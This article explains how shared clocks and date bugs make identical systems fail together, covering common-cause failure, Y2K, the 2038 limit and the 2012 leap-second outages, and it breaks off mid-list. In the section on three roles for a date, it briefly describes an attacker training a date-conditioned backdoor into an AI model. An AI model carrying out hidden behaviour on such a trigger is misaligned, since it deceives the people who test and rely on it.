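# Clock and calendar events that make identical systems fail at the same time

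## How a shared clock makes identical systems fail together

A synchronized failure occurs when many systems fail at nearly the same moment from one shared cause. Computers are prone to one kind of synchronized failure because machines running the same program have the same bugs, and machines with accurate clocks reach a given date together. If a bug matters only on that date, the machines can run without trouble for years and then go wrong within the same day, or the same second. The best-known case is the year 2000 problem, in which programs that stored years as two digits could read "00" as 1900. Navigation receivers and web servers have had similar problems. Large AI models bring a newer form of sharing, since a company may run many thousands of copies of one model and give all of them the same date each morning.

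A latent fault is a flaw that has no effect until a particular condition occurs. A time trigger is a date, time or counter value that activates such a fault.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues) distinguishes a fault (the cause) from an error (a wrong state inside the system) and a failure (incorrect service to users). Suppose a program renews a yearly licence by adding one to the year. That line of code is a fault from the day a programmer writes it, but it does no harm until the next leap day, which may be almost four years away. On 29 February 2028, it produces an error by writing an expiry date of 29 February 2029, which does not exist. If another routine then rejects the date and locks the customer out, the system has failed. If the routine changes the date to 28 February instead, the error does not lead to a failure.

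Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, describes a dormant fault (called a latent fault here) as one that becomes active in response to a specific trigger and may become dormant again when the trigger goes away. The licence program works correctly on 1 March, so anyone who starts looking for the bug that morning will have trouble reproducing it, though the bad dates the program wrote are still in the database.

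### Four conditions

For a time trigger to produce a synchronized failure, four things have to hold:

1. The copies share a flaw.
2. They read the same time.
3. The flawed code runs at that time.
4. Nothing staggers or contains the result.

Identical systems share the same flaws, and ordinary testing can miss a flaw that appears only on a certain date because it checks how a system behaves now. NRC (2024), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on digital control systems, warns that latent design defects can survive verification, validation and testing, and that particular events or plant conditions can trigger them in the redundant parts of a safety system. Redundancy means keeping spare copies in case one breaks, and it helps little when the spare has the same defect. On its first flight in 1996, the Ariane 5 rocket carried two inertial reference units with identical hardware and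 software. A number too large for its storage space shut down the backup, then the active unit for the same reason, and the launcher was lost. The trigger was a value from the flight, but a date could trigger a shared defect in the same way.

Identical systems have to get their shared time from somewhere. Avižienis and colleagues list time and GPS, alongside power and cooling, among the outside services that make up a system's infrastructure. A computer whose clock is a week behind reaches the triggering date a week late, and one whose clock never passes that date is unaffected. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry for *EN 62340* (2010), a European standard on common-cause failure in nuclear control systems, includes avoiding dependence on external dates among the design measures.

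When a program runs the flawed code depends on what the program is for. If a date fault takes effect on 1 January, a web server that checks the date on every request will fail in the first second of the year. A payroll program with the same fault that runs on the 28th of each month won't fail until four weeks later, by which time its owners may have read about the earlier failures.

The last condition concerns what happens after the first copies go wrong. Operators may have staggered the trigger so that some machines reach it hours before others, or they may have a fallback that keeps a wrong date from stopping the service. Each of the four conditions can be partly met; for example, if half the copies have a corrected version, half as many fail.

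### Ten thousand copies

A shared clock can do damage that the average number of failures doesn't show. If 10,000 copies of a program each fail with probability 0.001 on any given day, independently of one another, the expected number of failures is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 a day. The standard deviation is about 3, and the chance of more than 30 failures in a day is less than one in ten million. An operator who hires enough people to repair a dozen or so copies a day can keep up.

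If all the copies instead share one flaw that has a 0.001 probability of making every copy fail on any given day, the average is still 10 failures a day. But on 999 days in a thousand no copies fail, and on the remaining day all 10,000 fail at once. The standard deviation rises to about 316. A repair team that can handle 50 copies a day would be ample if failures were independent, but here it would need 200 days to clear the backlog, and no healthy copies would be left to carry the load.

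Reliability engineers file this under common-cause failure, which the NRC defines as the failure of multiple, usually identical, systems from a shared cause. They look for the features that tie a group of components together, such as a common design, common hardware, the same maintenance crew or the same surroundings. Then they need a number for how much of the total risk those ties account for. The simplest method is the beta-factor model, which splits each component's failure rate λ into an independent part and a common part:

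$$\lambda = \lambda_I + \lambda_C, \qquad \beta = \frac{\lambda_C}{\lambda}$$

Beta is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a shared cause, and the model assumes that such a cause takes out the whole group. With β = 0 all failures are independent. With β = 1 every failure is a failure of everything. Values in between mix the two, and even a small beta matters a good deal:

| | β = 0 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
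|---|---|---|---|
| Average failures a day | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Failures on an ordinary day | about 10 | about 9 | 0 |
| All 10,000 fail together | never, in practice | about once in 27 years | about once in 2.7 years |

A backup helps much less when it can fail from the same cause as the original. Let *q* be the probability that one copy fails on a given day, and β the fraction of those failures that hit every copy at once. The probability that two copies both fail that day is roughly βq + ((1 − β)q)². If q = 0.001 and β = 0, that is one in a million. If β = 0.1, it is about one in ten thousand, a hundred times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the first term, which represents shared failures. Adding a third or fourth identical copy barely lowers this probability, because the first term stays the same.

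The model fits clock faults imperfectly. It counts failures that share a cause but does not measure whether they happen at the same time. Common-cause failures in nuclear plants have tended to turn up at scattered times and to look like ordinary random breakdowns until someone examined them closely. Worn parts from one bad batch do not all break at once, whereas a time trigger makes failures simultaneous. The model also assumes a steady failure rate, so that past failures are a guide to future ones. A fault that waits for a date has no steady rate. The probability of 0.001 a day in the example reflects the operator's ignorance of the date, which is already fixed in the code. Estimating beta from ten years of maintenance records would not reveal a fault due in year eleven. However, a person who reads the code can, in principle, find the date in advance, which nobody can do for a worn bearing.

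### How computers get the time

Most computers keep time with a small quartz oscillator, which drifts. Without correction, the clocks on 10,000 machines would drift apart by seconds and then minutes, and a time trigger would reach the machines at different moments. Networks correct the drift by synchronizing machines to Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the world's civil time standard, which is based on a weighted average of hundreds of atomic clocks. GPS satellites also carry atomic clocks and broadcast the time along with their positions. Time servers get the time from GPS receivers or national laboratories and distribute it over the internet, usually by the Network Time Protocol (NTP).

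NTP usually corrects a computer's clock through many small changes. At a rate of one hundredth of a millisecond per second, correcting a full second takes nearly 28 hours (Huston, 2017, *A Postscript to the Leap Second*). As a result, machines on different continents commonly agree to within a few hundredths of a second. This is very useful for banks and telephone networks, but the more closely clocks agree, the closer together identical systems fail when a particular time triggers a fault.

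Many systems store the date as a single number, such as Unix time, which counts the seconds since the start of 1 January 1970 in UTC and treats every day as exactly 86,400 seconds. According to the GNU C Library's *Time Types*, the count ignores leap seconds, the occasional one-second corrections to UTC, which are due to end in May 2027 (Euronews, *World time to drop the leap second from May 2027*, 2026). The engineer who writes as aphyr (2024) calculated that at 18:51:26 UTC on 25 December 2024, Unix time was 1,735,152,686, but 27 more seconds than that had passed since 1970. Unix time therefore encodes a calendar date and only approximates elapsed time. A signed 32-bit counter, the size that many older systems use, will run out of room for the count and fail in 2038, according to The Open Group's *time* (2024).

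Programs can use either of two clocks, and the choice affects how close together in time their failures occur. The wall clock keeps the civil date and time. An administrator can set it, and it can jump. The monotonic clock measures elapsed time and never runs backwards. On Linux, it counts the seconds since the machine started, according to the *clock_getres* page of the Linux Programmer's Manual. Red Hat's *POSIX Clocks* recommends the monotonic clock for measuring the time between two events, because a change to the wall clock between two readings can make the result wrong.

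The Linux manual also distinguishes timers that wait for an absolute time from timers that wait for an interval. Changing the wall clock affects only the absolute timers. In a fleet of identical machines, an instruction to run at midnight on 1 January makes every machine run the same code at once. An instruction to run 30 days after start-up spreads the runs out if the machines started on different days, but not if they all started together, for example after a power cut or an update that restarted the whole fleet in one night.

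### Local midnight and UTC midnight

Identical systems can fail at the same local time or at the same instant, depending on which clock they read. A fault triggered by the date 1 January occurs at midnight in each time zone in turn if the program reads local time, but everywhere at once if it reads UTC.

| Place | When 1 January begins locally (in UTC) | Local time when 1 January begins in UTC |
|---|---|---|
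| Kiritimati, Kiribati | 10:00, 31 December | 14:00, 1 January |
| Auckland | 11:00, 31 December | 13:00, 1 January |
| Tokyo | 15:00, 31 December | 09:00, 1 January |
| London | 00:00, 1 January | 00:00, 1 January |
| New York | 05:00, 1 January | 19:00, 31 December |
| Pago Pago, American Samoa | 11:00, 1 January | 13:00, 31 December |

A fault triggered by local time reaches Pago Pago 25 hours after Kiritimati. Engineers in New York have 18 hours after it strikes Auckland to see what happened, telephone colleagues there, and prepare a correction or switch something off. A fault triggered by UTC strikes everywhere at once, so engineers get no warning from earlier time zones. It can also strike at an awkward local time, such as the early evening of New Year's Eve in New York, when the office is empty. Many operators run their servers on UTC wherever the machines stand because it keeps their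 records consistent, but this removes the delay between time zones that would otherwise stagger the failures.

### Models, instances and the date

An AI language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a program uses to turn one piece of text into another. The developer trains the model by having a computer adjust the weights repeatedly until the model predicts a huge body of text well. The weights then normally stay the same until the developer releases a new version. An instance is one running copy of the model. All instances of a model share the same weights, so they also share any flaws left by training. Two instances can still answer the same question differently, because different users give them different text and most services add some randomness to the choice of words.

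A model's training data contain little or nothing from after a certain date, called the training cutoff. The model's weights don't contain a clock either, so an instance gets today's date as text, typically in the system prompt, which the developer, the provider or the model's own template places before the user's message. An instance can also look up the date if the developer has connected it to a tool for that. A provider that writes the date into every system prompt supplies its instances with the date roughly as a time server supplies computers with the time.

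### Three roles for a date

A date can contribute to this kind of failure in three different ways, which are easy to confuse because the symptom, many systems failing at once, may look the same.

Sometimes the date triggers a fault that nobody intended. A programmer saved space or forgot a case, and the flaw caused no failure until that date. Nobody chose the date, and the remedy is to find and fix the flaw.

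Expiry is different, because the software may be working exactly as designed. A security certificate carries a date after which browsers should refuse it, and a provider of AI models may announce a day when it will shut off an old model. Anyone can read these dates. Failures usually happen because someone didn't renew or replace the certificate or model in time, and many systems relied on it. A training cutoff is only loosely similar to an expiry date, because the model keeps working after that day and its information gradually goes out of date.

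An attacker can also choose the date that triggers a fault. Avižienis and colleagues classify malicious faults separately from accidents and honest mistakes, and the distinction matters for testing. An attacker can train hidden behaviour into a model so that it appears only when the model is given a particular date (a date-conditioned backdoor). A tester who moves the clock forward to look for accidental faults knows to try the end of a century, a leap day and the day a counter reaches its maximum value, but an attacker can pick any day that suits the attack.

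## The year 2000 problem and other date fields that run out

The year 2000 problem arose because programmers stored years as two digits to save space. Business programs in the 1960s often kept their data on punched cards with 80 columns, and leaving the "19" off every year freed columns for other data. Few programmers expected their code to still be in use at the end of the century. According to Martyn Thomas's *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017), Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, told Congress in 1998 that he had written such programs himself and had been proud of the space he saved. Thomas, a British software engineer, led international year 2000 services at the consultancy Deloitte for several years in the 1990s, so he saw the repair work firsthand and has a personal interest in how it is judged.

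### Arithmetic with two-digit years

A pension office's program might use two-digit years and calculate age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year. For a woman born in 1935, it gets 99 − 35 = 64 in 1999 and 00 − 35 = −35 in 2000. If the program rejects negative ages, it leaves her record out of that month's run. If the age field has no room for a minus sign, it records her age as 35 and her pension stops. Something similar happened at the German Opera in Berlin, where payroll software treated children born in 1995 as 95-year-olds and cut off their parents' family subsidy.

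Loans go wrong in the same way. Suppose a bank lends $1,000 on 1 January 1998 at 5% simple interest, and the customer repays it on 1 January 2000. The correct interest and the two-digit version are:

$$1000 \times 0.05 \times (2000 - 1998) = 100, \qquad 1000 \times 0.05 \times (0 - 98) = -4900$$

The bank owes the customer $4,900 on the second calculation. A video shop in New York State made the opposite mistake and billed a customer $91,250 for renting one film for a hundred years, or $2.50 a day for 36,500 days.

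Sorting fails because programs often store a date as a two-digit year, month and day run together. The last day of 1999 becomes 991231 and the next day becomes 000101, a smaller number, so the newest record is sorted as the oldest. An automated radio station in New Zealand kept replaying the 11 p.m. news from New Year's Eve because its software treated 99 as later than 00.

Expiry checks that compare two-digit years can fail long before 2000. In 1997, a new bank card with an expiry year of "00" looked 97 years out of date. Visa found that about a tenth of card machines could not handle such cards and asked its member banks to temporarily stop issuing them. The problem generally arises as soon as a program has to process a date in 2000, which was 1970 for 30-year mortgages and 1996 for four-year driving licences.

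Many personal computers had a related hardware fault. Their clock chip advanced only the last two digits of the year and kept the century in a separate memory location, usually set to 19. At midnight the year went from 1999 to 1900. The DOS operating system did not accept dates before 1980, so it reset the date to a day in 1980. Factories used the same kind of computer to control equipment, so they had the fault too.

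### The leap day

A year divisible by 4 is a leap year, unless it is divisible by 100 but not by 400. So 1900 had no 29 February, but 2000 did. Programmers who knew only the divisible-by-4 rule got 2000 right by luck. If they knew the exception for centuries but forgot the 400 rule, their programs would go straight from 28 February 2000 to 1 March and stay a day ahead. A program that interpreted 00 as 1900 would make the same mistake even if it used the full rule.

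Software can also fail on the 366th day of a leap year. On 31 December 1996, control software at an aluminium plant subtracted 366 from 366, got zero where it needed a positive number, and shut the plant down, damaging equipment. Staff at a sister plant in Tasmania with the same software heard about it in time to override the system by hand. Thomas reproduces this account from the International Y2K Cooperation Center, a body set up under the United Nations. The account first places the damaged plant in Western Australia and later in New Zealand, so it may contain other errors. New Zealand fits the warning better, because midnight there comes two hours before midnight in Tasmania.

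### How organisations repaired their systems

The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, divided year 2000 work into stages in *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997). The GAO wanted agencies to finish changing their code by mid-1998, leaving more than a year for testing. At the end of August 1997, only half of the 24 largest departments and agencies had worked out which systems needed attention.

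An agency first had to make an inventory of its systems, their owners and the other systems they exchanged data with, and check whether it still had the source code (the version of a program that people can read and edit). Many organisations had lost track of what they had. Thomas addressed a meeting of 60 IT directors from one large British group and found that none of them was confident of rebuilding their key systems without introducing errors. One oil company had more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms.

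Agencies did not have time to fix everything, so the GAO told them to rank each system by how much damage its failure would do and when it would probably fail. Systems that an agency could not work without came first, and some marginal ones could wait until after 2000.

Programmers then converted, replaced or retired each system. In 1996, the estimated price of conversion was $1 to $2 per line of code, with a forecast of more than $4 by 1998. According to Thomas, the price fell to a few cents as automated tools improved, which helped anyone who had started late. Repaired and unrepaired systems had to work together for months, so programmers also wrote "bridges" to convert dates passing between them. A mismatch in date formats could stop an otherwise sound system. Willemssen of the GAO told Congress in *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000) that a file transfer failed at the Oak Ridge nuclear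 facility in Tennessee because the system that accounts for nuclear material had begun putting four-digit years in its file identifiers, while the transfer software was still set up for two-digit years.

The GAO expected testing to take more than half the money. Because false dates can corrupt live data, a team would copy the system to an isolated machine, set the clock to a few minutes before midnight on 31 December 1999 and let it run. When the car maker Chrysler tried this across a whole assembly plant in 1997, the security system would not let anyone in or out and the time clocks that recorded working hours failed. At the Millennium Dome in London, errors scrolled off the screen faster than anyone could read them. The GAO estimated that formal tests catch 80–90% of software errors and that the rest turn up in use.

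Agencies wrote contingency plans for systems that might fail. Oak Ridge staff used magnetic tape to move their files until they had corrected the fault. Guam's replacement computers for food stamps and several other welfare programmes were not ready in time, so its staff processed the cases by hand. 1 January 2000 was also a Saturday, which gave most organisations two days to test and correct their systems before business resumed.

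### Widening the field or choosing a pivot

One of the two main ways to fix a date was to widen the year field to four digits, which removed the ambiguity until the year 10000. But every file, screen and program that used the date also had to change, including those belonging to suppliers and customers.

Windowing, which was cheaper, leaves two-digit years in the stored data, and the program works out the century from a pivot. With a pivot of 20, the program reads 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999.

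| Stored year | Unrepaired | Pivot of 20 | Pivot of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1999 | 1999 | 1999 |
| 00 | 1900 | 2000 | 2000 |
| 19 | 1919 | 2019 | 2019 |
| 20 | 1920 | 1920 | 2020 |
| 49 | 1949 | 1949 | 2049 |
| 50 | 1950 | 1950 | 1950 |

A window covers only a hundred years, so a program with a pivot of 20 cannot record a date in 1915. Two companies that exchange records also need the same pivot. If one uses 20 and the other 50, a loan due in "35" is read as due in 1935 by the first and 2035 by the second. Every fixed window eventually runs out. A sliding window avoids this by moving forward with the current date, but a program can then start to read an old record's date as a century later.

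A rough estimate from *New Scientist*, relayed by Joho the Blog's *Y2K’s 1% solution* (2020), is that windowing made up 80% of all year 2000 repairs. Because people like round numbers, programs with no code in common can share a pivot and expire on the same day. Randomly chosen pivots would have spread the new deadlines across many decades.

### What failed around 1 January 2000

*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, contains the fullest official list of incidents. The list is more than ten pages long and ranges from 800 slot machines in Delaware to blood analysers in Sri Lanka. The committee took the entries from news services and other sources it thought reliable, but could not check each incident or be sure that the date had caused it. The list probably omits many incidents, since companies had no reason to publicise faults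 they had already fixed. Thirty-two countries officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had described incidents in many of them.

One of the most serious American failures affected military intelligence. Shortly after midnight Greenwich Mean Time, early evening in Washington, the Defense Department could no longer process information from one of its satellite systems. The fault was in the ground station, not the satellites. Willemssen reported that backup procedures covered the most urgent needs and that the system returned to full operation on 3 January. Thomas adds that a botched year 2000 repair caused the failure, and that processing stopped completely for two and a half hours and then handled very little data, from five satellites, for several days.

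Systems that warn of dangerous wind shifts near runways stopped at eight US airports, including LaGuardia and Denver, when Greenwich time reached the year 2000. The airports are in three time zones, but the systems failed together because they all used Greenwich time. Technicians restarted them, which took between 5 minutes and 2 hours 12 minutes. The aviation authority had no backup for them, so the outage would have mattered if the weather had been bad that evening.

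Payment failures were more spread out. In Britain, some card terminals supplied by the bank HSBC checked dates four working days ahead, so they began rejecting cards in the last days of December 1999. The fault affected about 5% of the terminals that banks supplied, and engineers had mostly fixed it by the morning of 30 December. In the United States, more than 7,000 small merchants had not installed an upgrade to their card software, and their customers received over 470,000 duplicate charges. The supplier said it had warned the merchants in February 1999. Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, paid at least $50 million to hospitals and nursing homes a day late because a bank could not receive its transactions electronically.

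In the worst medical case, a laboratory computer system used in nine British hospitals began to miscalculate mothers' dates of birth in January 2000, after ten years without trouble. It produced no error message. A mother's age affects the estimated risk that her baby has Down's syndrome, so more than 150 women received wrong results, and some at high risk were told they needed no further tests. The fault was discovered only after a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusually high number of babies with the condition.

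The sources disagree about how badly nuclear power plants were affected. Thomas lists 15 reactor shutdowns in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States. The Senate committee's section on utilities lists minor faults in non-safety systems at seven plants and a 45% cut in output at a plant in Ukraine. Both lists draw partly on press reports, so the figure of 15 shutdowns needs better support before anyone relies on it.

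Only some failures clustered at midnight, because payrolls run monthly, tax systems run yearly, and many organisations had begun their 2000 financial year during 1999. The research firm Gartner expected about a third of the failures to fall in 1999, with a peak in mid-2000 and a few continuing until 2003.

### Did the repair prevent a disaster?

Nobody kept a proper account of what the repair cost. The Senate committee collected these figures:

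| Source of estimate | Coverage | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Management and Budget | US federal government | $8.34 billion |
| Commerce Department | US government and business | about $100 billion |
| International Data Corporation | United States | $134 billion |
| Gartner | United States | $150–225 billion |
| International Data Corporation | World | $320 billion |
| A *Newsweek* journalist | World | $500 billion |

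The American spending totals differ by a factor of more than two. They also include new equipment that organisations would have bought eventually, so the date fault cost less than the spending attributed to it.

The Senate committee judged that the spending was necessary. The Australian economist John Quiggin, who had publicly doubted the threat in 1999, disagreed. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), he argued that most of the spending was a waste and that, outside a few critical systems, organisations should have waited for faults to appear and then fixed them ("fix on failure").

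His best evidence comes from those who prepared less. Italy's official year 2000 body did not meet until February 1999, and British and American commentators expected serious trouble there. Many small firms and schools everywhere did almost nothing. Yet neither Italy nor the small firms suffered much, which counts heavily against the predictions of general collapse.

Italy's experience is weaker as proof that repair was unnecessary. Italy did less than the United States, but figures reproduced by Thomas still put its 1999 spending at $2.5 billion, or about $97 per telephone line, against $195 in the United States. Telephone lines are a crude stand-in for computers, and the figures leave out earlier years, when the Americans had probably spent far more. The Senate committee thought that outsiders had also underestimated how much work the late starters did in the last two months of 1999. Some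 late starters set their clocks back, which postponed the problem. In Italy, the system at Bari's central court erased its data for 1999, and courthouse systems failed in Naples and Venice.

Defenders of the repair also point out that Italy and the small firms used software that others had already repaired. When a supplier corrects an accounting package for its largest customer, all its other customers can use the corrected version. Thomas gives this as one reason late starters escaped. If he is right, the comparison cannot show what would have happened if nobody had made repairs.

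Quiggin replied that, according to the official story in the 1990s, every organisation had to check vast numbers of individual devices, and shared software would not have done that for Italy. He also asked why Australia did not wait too, if waiting for others worked so well. This is a fair question for Australia alone, but waiting would not have worked as a policy for everyone, because somebody had to pay for the first corrections and tools.

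Quiggin also argued from Gartner's forecast that 35% of failures would occur in 1999, which implies roughly twice as many in 2000. Since nobody had reported a critical failure in 1999, his best estimate for 2000 was also zero, even without further repairs. The lack of reported failures was good evidence about accounting systems, many of which had already dealt with the 2000 financial year, but weak evidence about other systems. If the expected number of critical failures in 1999 had been three, and they were independent, there would still have been a 5% chance of seeing none, and the expected number for 2000 would have been between five and six. Failures with a common date are not independent, so the chance of seeing none in 1999 was higher still.

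The best evidence that the year 2000 repairs were needed comes from testing. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. When engineers at a Swedish nuclear plant moved the date forward, the reactor's computers could not recognise it and shut the reactor down. Such tests prove that the faults were real and would have taken effect, but not how much harm would have followed. The Swedish reactor failed safely by shutting down, and an operator might have restarted it the same day or needed weeks.

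Tests also suggest that people overestimated the danger from chips inside machinery. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers. About 10% used dates, and 4% of those had a fault, which is three or four controllers. In late 1998 experts predicted that 2–3% of embedded chips would fail. By the last quarter of 1999 the estimate given to the Senate committee was 0.001%. A factory still has to check all its controllers to find the few faulty ones.

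Quiggin attributes the overspending to the unequal risks managers faced. A manager who skipped the repair would save some money if nothing happened but could lose a lawsuit if something did, whereas nobody would sue over a repair that turned out to be unnecessary. These incentives make waste likely, but they don't show how much there was. Thomas accepts part of the criticism, saying that some suppliers refused to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock so that they could sell replacements.

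The two men disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In *Y2K*, written twenty-five years later, Quiggin exempts critical systems that depend on exact timing from his criticism, and in replies to readers he accepts that repair succeeded in large organisations with such systems. He objects to the checking of microwave ovens, where the evidence supports him, and to the bills that small businesses paid. No government carried out a study that could settle the matter for the large middle group of payroll, billing and hospital laboratory systems. Australia's official report on an estimated A$12 billion of spending was 17 pages long and contained no cost-benefit analysis. The Down's syndrome tests are a reason to be cautious about fix on failure for these middle-group systems, because the method depends on somebody noticing the failure.

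### Deadlines after 2000

In its final report, the Senate committee warned that windowed software might have problems at its pivot year. On 2 January 2020, parking meters in New York stopped accepting cards because their software had an end date of 1 January, which the manufacturer, Parkeon, had never updated. In a statement quoted by Slashdot (2020), the city's transport department said that the rejections had started in Australia and spread as the date reached other cities. Crews had to reconfigure New York's 14,000 meters one at a time, but drivers could still pay with coins or by phone.

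Many reports called this an expired year 2000 window. The security company Sophos, in *Is the Y2K bug alive after all?* (2020), cautioned against assuming so, and a fixed end date could have got into the software in other ways. The wrestling game *WWE 2K20* stopped working at midnight on 1 January 2020, and its developers issued a fix within a day. Splunk, a program that many large companies use to search computer records, had a similar fault, but its maker found it in November 2019 and sent out a correction the same week. Slashdot's *This Year's Y2K20 Bug Came Directly From 'A Lazy Fix'* (2020) reports *New Scientist*'s view that both faults came from windowing. If so, the game's programmers must have reused old code or repeated an old habit, because the game went on sale only in October 2019. The programmer Jef Poskanzer, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Y2K20?* (2020), believed that a fair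 number of systems were reading 2020 as 1920, but no official body counted them.

A date can also outgrow its field when software packs it into an ordinary number. Microsoft Exchange, a mail server that organisations run themselves, labelled each update to its malware scanner with a two-digit year, the month, the day and a four-digit suffix. The scanner stored this label as a signed 32-bit integer, which cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. Labels from 2021 fitted because they began with 21, but the first label of 2022 was 2201010001. On 1 January 2022 the scanner crashed when it tried to read that label, and mail queued up around the world until administrators switched the scanner off or ran Microsoft's repair script. As a quick fix, Microsoft numbered the next updates as if they came from 33 December 2021, which kept them under the limit.

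The same limit applies to Unix time, the count of seconds since the start of 1970. A signed 32-bit number uses one bit for the sign and 31 for the size, so the largest count it can hold is:

$$2^{31} - 1 = 2{,}147{,}483{,}647 \text{ seconds} = 24{,}855 \text{ days} + 11{,}647 \text{ seconds}$$

A signed 32-bit counter of seconds since the start of 1970 reaches its maximum value, 2,147,483,647, at 03:14:07 UTC on 19 January 2038. One second later it typically wraps round to −2,147,483,648, which a program reads as 20:45:52 UTC on 13 December 1901. GPS receivers have counters that wrap in a similar way.

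Unlike most two-digit-year faults, the 2038 fault follows UTC, so time zones will not stagger the failures. Programs that calculate future dates will fail sooner, and one that calculates the end of a 20-year loan has been at risk since January 2018. The Senate committee expected little trouble in 2038, partly because the limit affected only particular software systems, whereas programmers everywhere used two-digit years. Operating systems descended from or modelled on Unix have since spread to most of the world's phones and servers, so the first part of that reasoning now looks dated.

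Repairing it again means choosing between a permanent change and a postponement. A 64-bit counter lasts for about 292 billion years. Dropping the sign from a 32-bit counter moves the limit to February 2106, but the counter can then no longer represent dates before 1970. A programmer of small embedded devices commented under Quiggin's retrospective that he was already making one or the other change to the systems he maintained. In the same discussion, an engineer who had worked on medical laboratory software recalled finding a file with room for only nine digits of Unix time. It would have failed on 9 September 2001, when the count reached one billion.

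Most new phones, servers and desktop computers already use 64-bit time. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, gained full support for it on 32-bit machines in 2020. Programs and their shared libraries have to change together because they must expect dates of the same size. Debian, one of the main versions of Linux, completed that change in its August 2025 release for every 32-bit processor family it supports except the old Intel PC type, which it left unchanged so that existing programs would keep running.

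As of 2026, the harder part of the work is fixing stored data and equipment that nobody updates. A database column or file format with a 32-bit time field has the same limit on a 64-bit computer, so installing a new operating system does not fix it. A 32-bit controller installed in a building or factory in 2026 will reach the 2038 deadline if it stays in use for twelve years.

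## Leap seconds, from the 2012 outages to abolition

Leap seconds are harder to prepare for than the overflow of a 32-bit time counter, which can be predicted decades ahead. They depend on the Earth's irregular rotation, so timekeepers announce each one only about six months in advance. Timekeepers have added 27 leap seconds to UTC since 1972, the last at the end of 2016. Because a leap second is part of UTC, it occurs at the same instant everywhere, so time zones do not stagger any failures it triggers.

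### Why UTC has leap seconds

Atomic clocks count seconds of fixed length, but the Earth does not turn in exactly 86,400 of them. If each day lasts 2 milliseconds too long, the difference adds up to a whole second after 500 days. According to *The Leap Second is History. Long Live the 'Leap Hour'* (Dickinson, 2026), friction from the tides lengthens the day by about 2.3 milliseconds per century. Earthquakes, melting ice and other movements of mass also change the length of the day.

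UTC runs at the rate of atomic clocks. Until now, timekeepers have kept it within 0.9 seconds of UT1, a time scale based on the Earth's rotation. When the gap nears that limit, the International Earth Rotation and Reference Systems Service announces a leap second, normally for the end of June or December. A clock that follows the rule exactly shows 23:59:59, then 23:59:60, then 00:00:00.

Unix time has no number for 23:59:60, because it gives every day 86,400 seconds. Linux, the operating system on most web servers, normally deals with the extra second by setting its wall clock back and counting the same second twice. On 30 June 2012 the count went like this:

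| UTC | Unix time on a Linux machine |
|---|---|
| 23:59:58 | 1,341,100,798 |
| 23:59:59 | 1,341,100,799 |
| 23:59:60 | 1,341,100,799 |
| 00:00:00 | 1,341,100,800 |

During the repeated second, time stamps no longer show the order of events, so a payment stamped 1,341,100,799.2 may have come after one stamped 1,341,100,799.7. In *Tik tock* (Almeida, 2026), Adam Dunford, who looks after New Zealand's atomic clocks, says that most software assumes a minute has 60 seconds and that there is no universally adopted way to insert another. A programmer can write the rule for leap days into a program once, but leap seconds follow no such rule, so computers need a table of past ones that someone has to keep up to date.

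### How one second overloaded Linux servers in 2012

The leap second of 30 June 2012 came at 5 p.m. on Saturday in California and 10 a.m. on Sunday in Sydney. Within minutes, many Linux servers were running their processors at full load but doing little useful work.

The fault was in the kernel's high-resolution timers, which wake programs at precise times. The timer code kept its own copy of the difference between the monotonic clock and the wall clock. The kernel normally updated this copy when somebody changed the wall clock. But the code that inserted the leap second set the wall clock back one second without updating the copy, so the timers were then one second ahead of the wall clock.

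This hardly mattered for many tasks. A backup due at 03:00:00 would have started at 02:59:59. Programs that repeatedly wait for very short periods caused the trouble.

A large program usually divides its work among threads, which run side by side and share data. To stop two threads from changing the same data at once, the program uses locks, and a thread that finds a lock taken has to wait. On Linux it can ask the kernel to wake it when the lock becomes free or when the wall clock reaches a set time, whichever comes first. (The kernel feature that handles these waits is called a futex.)

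Suppose a thread went to sleep at 00:00:10.0 with a timeout at 00:00:10.1. The clock used for timers already read 00:00:11.0, so the timeout had passed and the kernel woke the thread at once. The thread still had nothing to do, so it went back to sleep for another tenth of a second, and the kernel again woke it immediately. This loop could repeat thousands of times a second, which kept a processor core fully busy. Any wait of less than a second failed in this way.

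The loops continued after the leap second until an administrator restarted the machine or set its clock. Setting the clock to the time it already showed was enough, because that made the kernel update the timers' copy. John Stultz, who worked on the kernel's timekeeping code, traced the fault and published a fix within days.

Java programs were particularly vulnerable because many of them use short timed waits. Reddit ran on a Java database called Cassandra, and engineers at Meta later wrote that the site had been unreachable for 30 to 40 minutes. Mozilla staff reported that Java services for storing and searching data had stopped working properly at midnight Greenwich time. LinkedIn also had problems. The German hosting company Hetzner told customers that its computers' power draw had risen by about a megawatt overnight, which it blamed on the leap second.

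The airline failure had the most visible effects. Amadeus, a travel technology company, runs a system called Altéa that hundreds of airlines use for check-in and ground control. Altéa crashed at the leap second, disrupting Qantas and Virgin Australia in the middle of Sunday morning. Amadeus told PhocusWire that a "Linux bug" had taken Altéa out for less than an hour, while press reports described around two hours of disruption and more than 400 delayed Qantas flights. Both accounts may be right, since checking in passengers by hand creates queues that outlast the computer fault. Amadeus's statement did not identify the bug, so the timer fault is the likely but unconfirmed cause.

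Linux had other leap-second bugs, and people often confuse them with this one. *Leaping seconds and looping servers* (BenHutchings, 2012) listed two that could freeze a machine. In the older one, which developers had fixed in earlier versions, the kernel could lock up at midnight while writing a log message. The other, fixed in version 3.4 of the kernel, could strike when the kernel received NTP's notice of a coming leap second, which might be hours before midnight. A week after the outages, BenHutchings was still trying to find out what had gone wrong in two older versions that many servers used. A server with the fix for one of these freezes would still have had the timer fault.

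Many Linux machines came through the night without trouble, for several reasons:

- Some kernel versions did not contain the timer fault.
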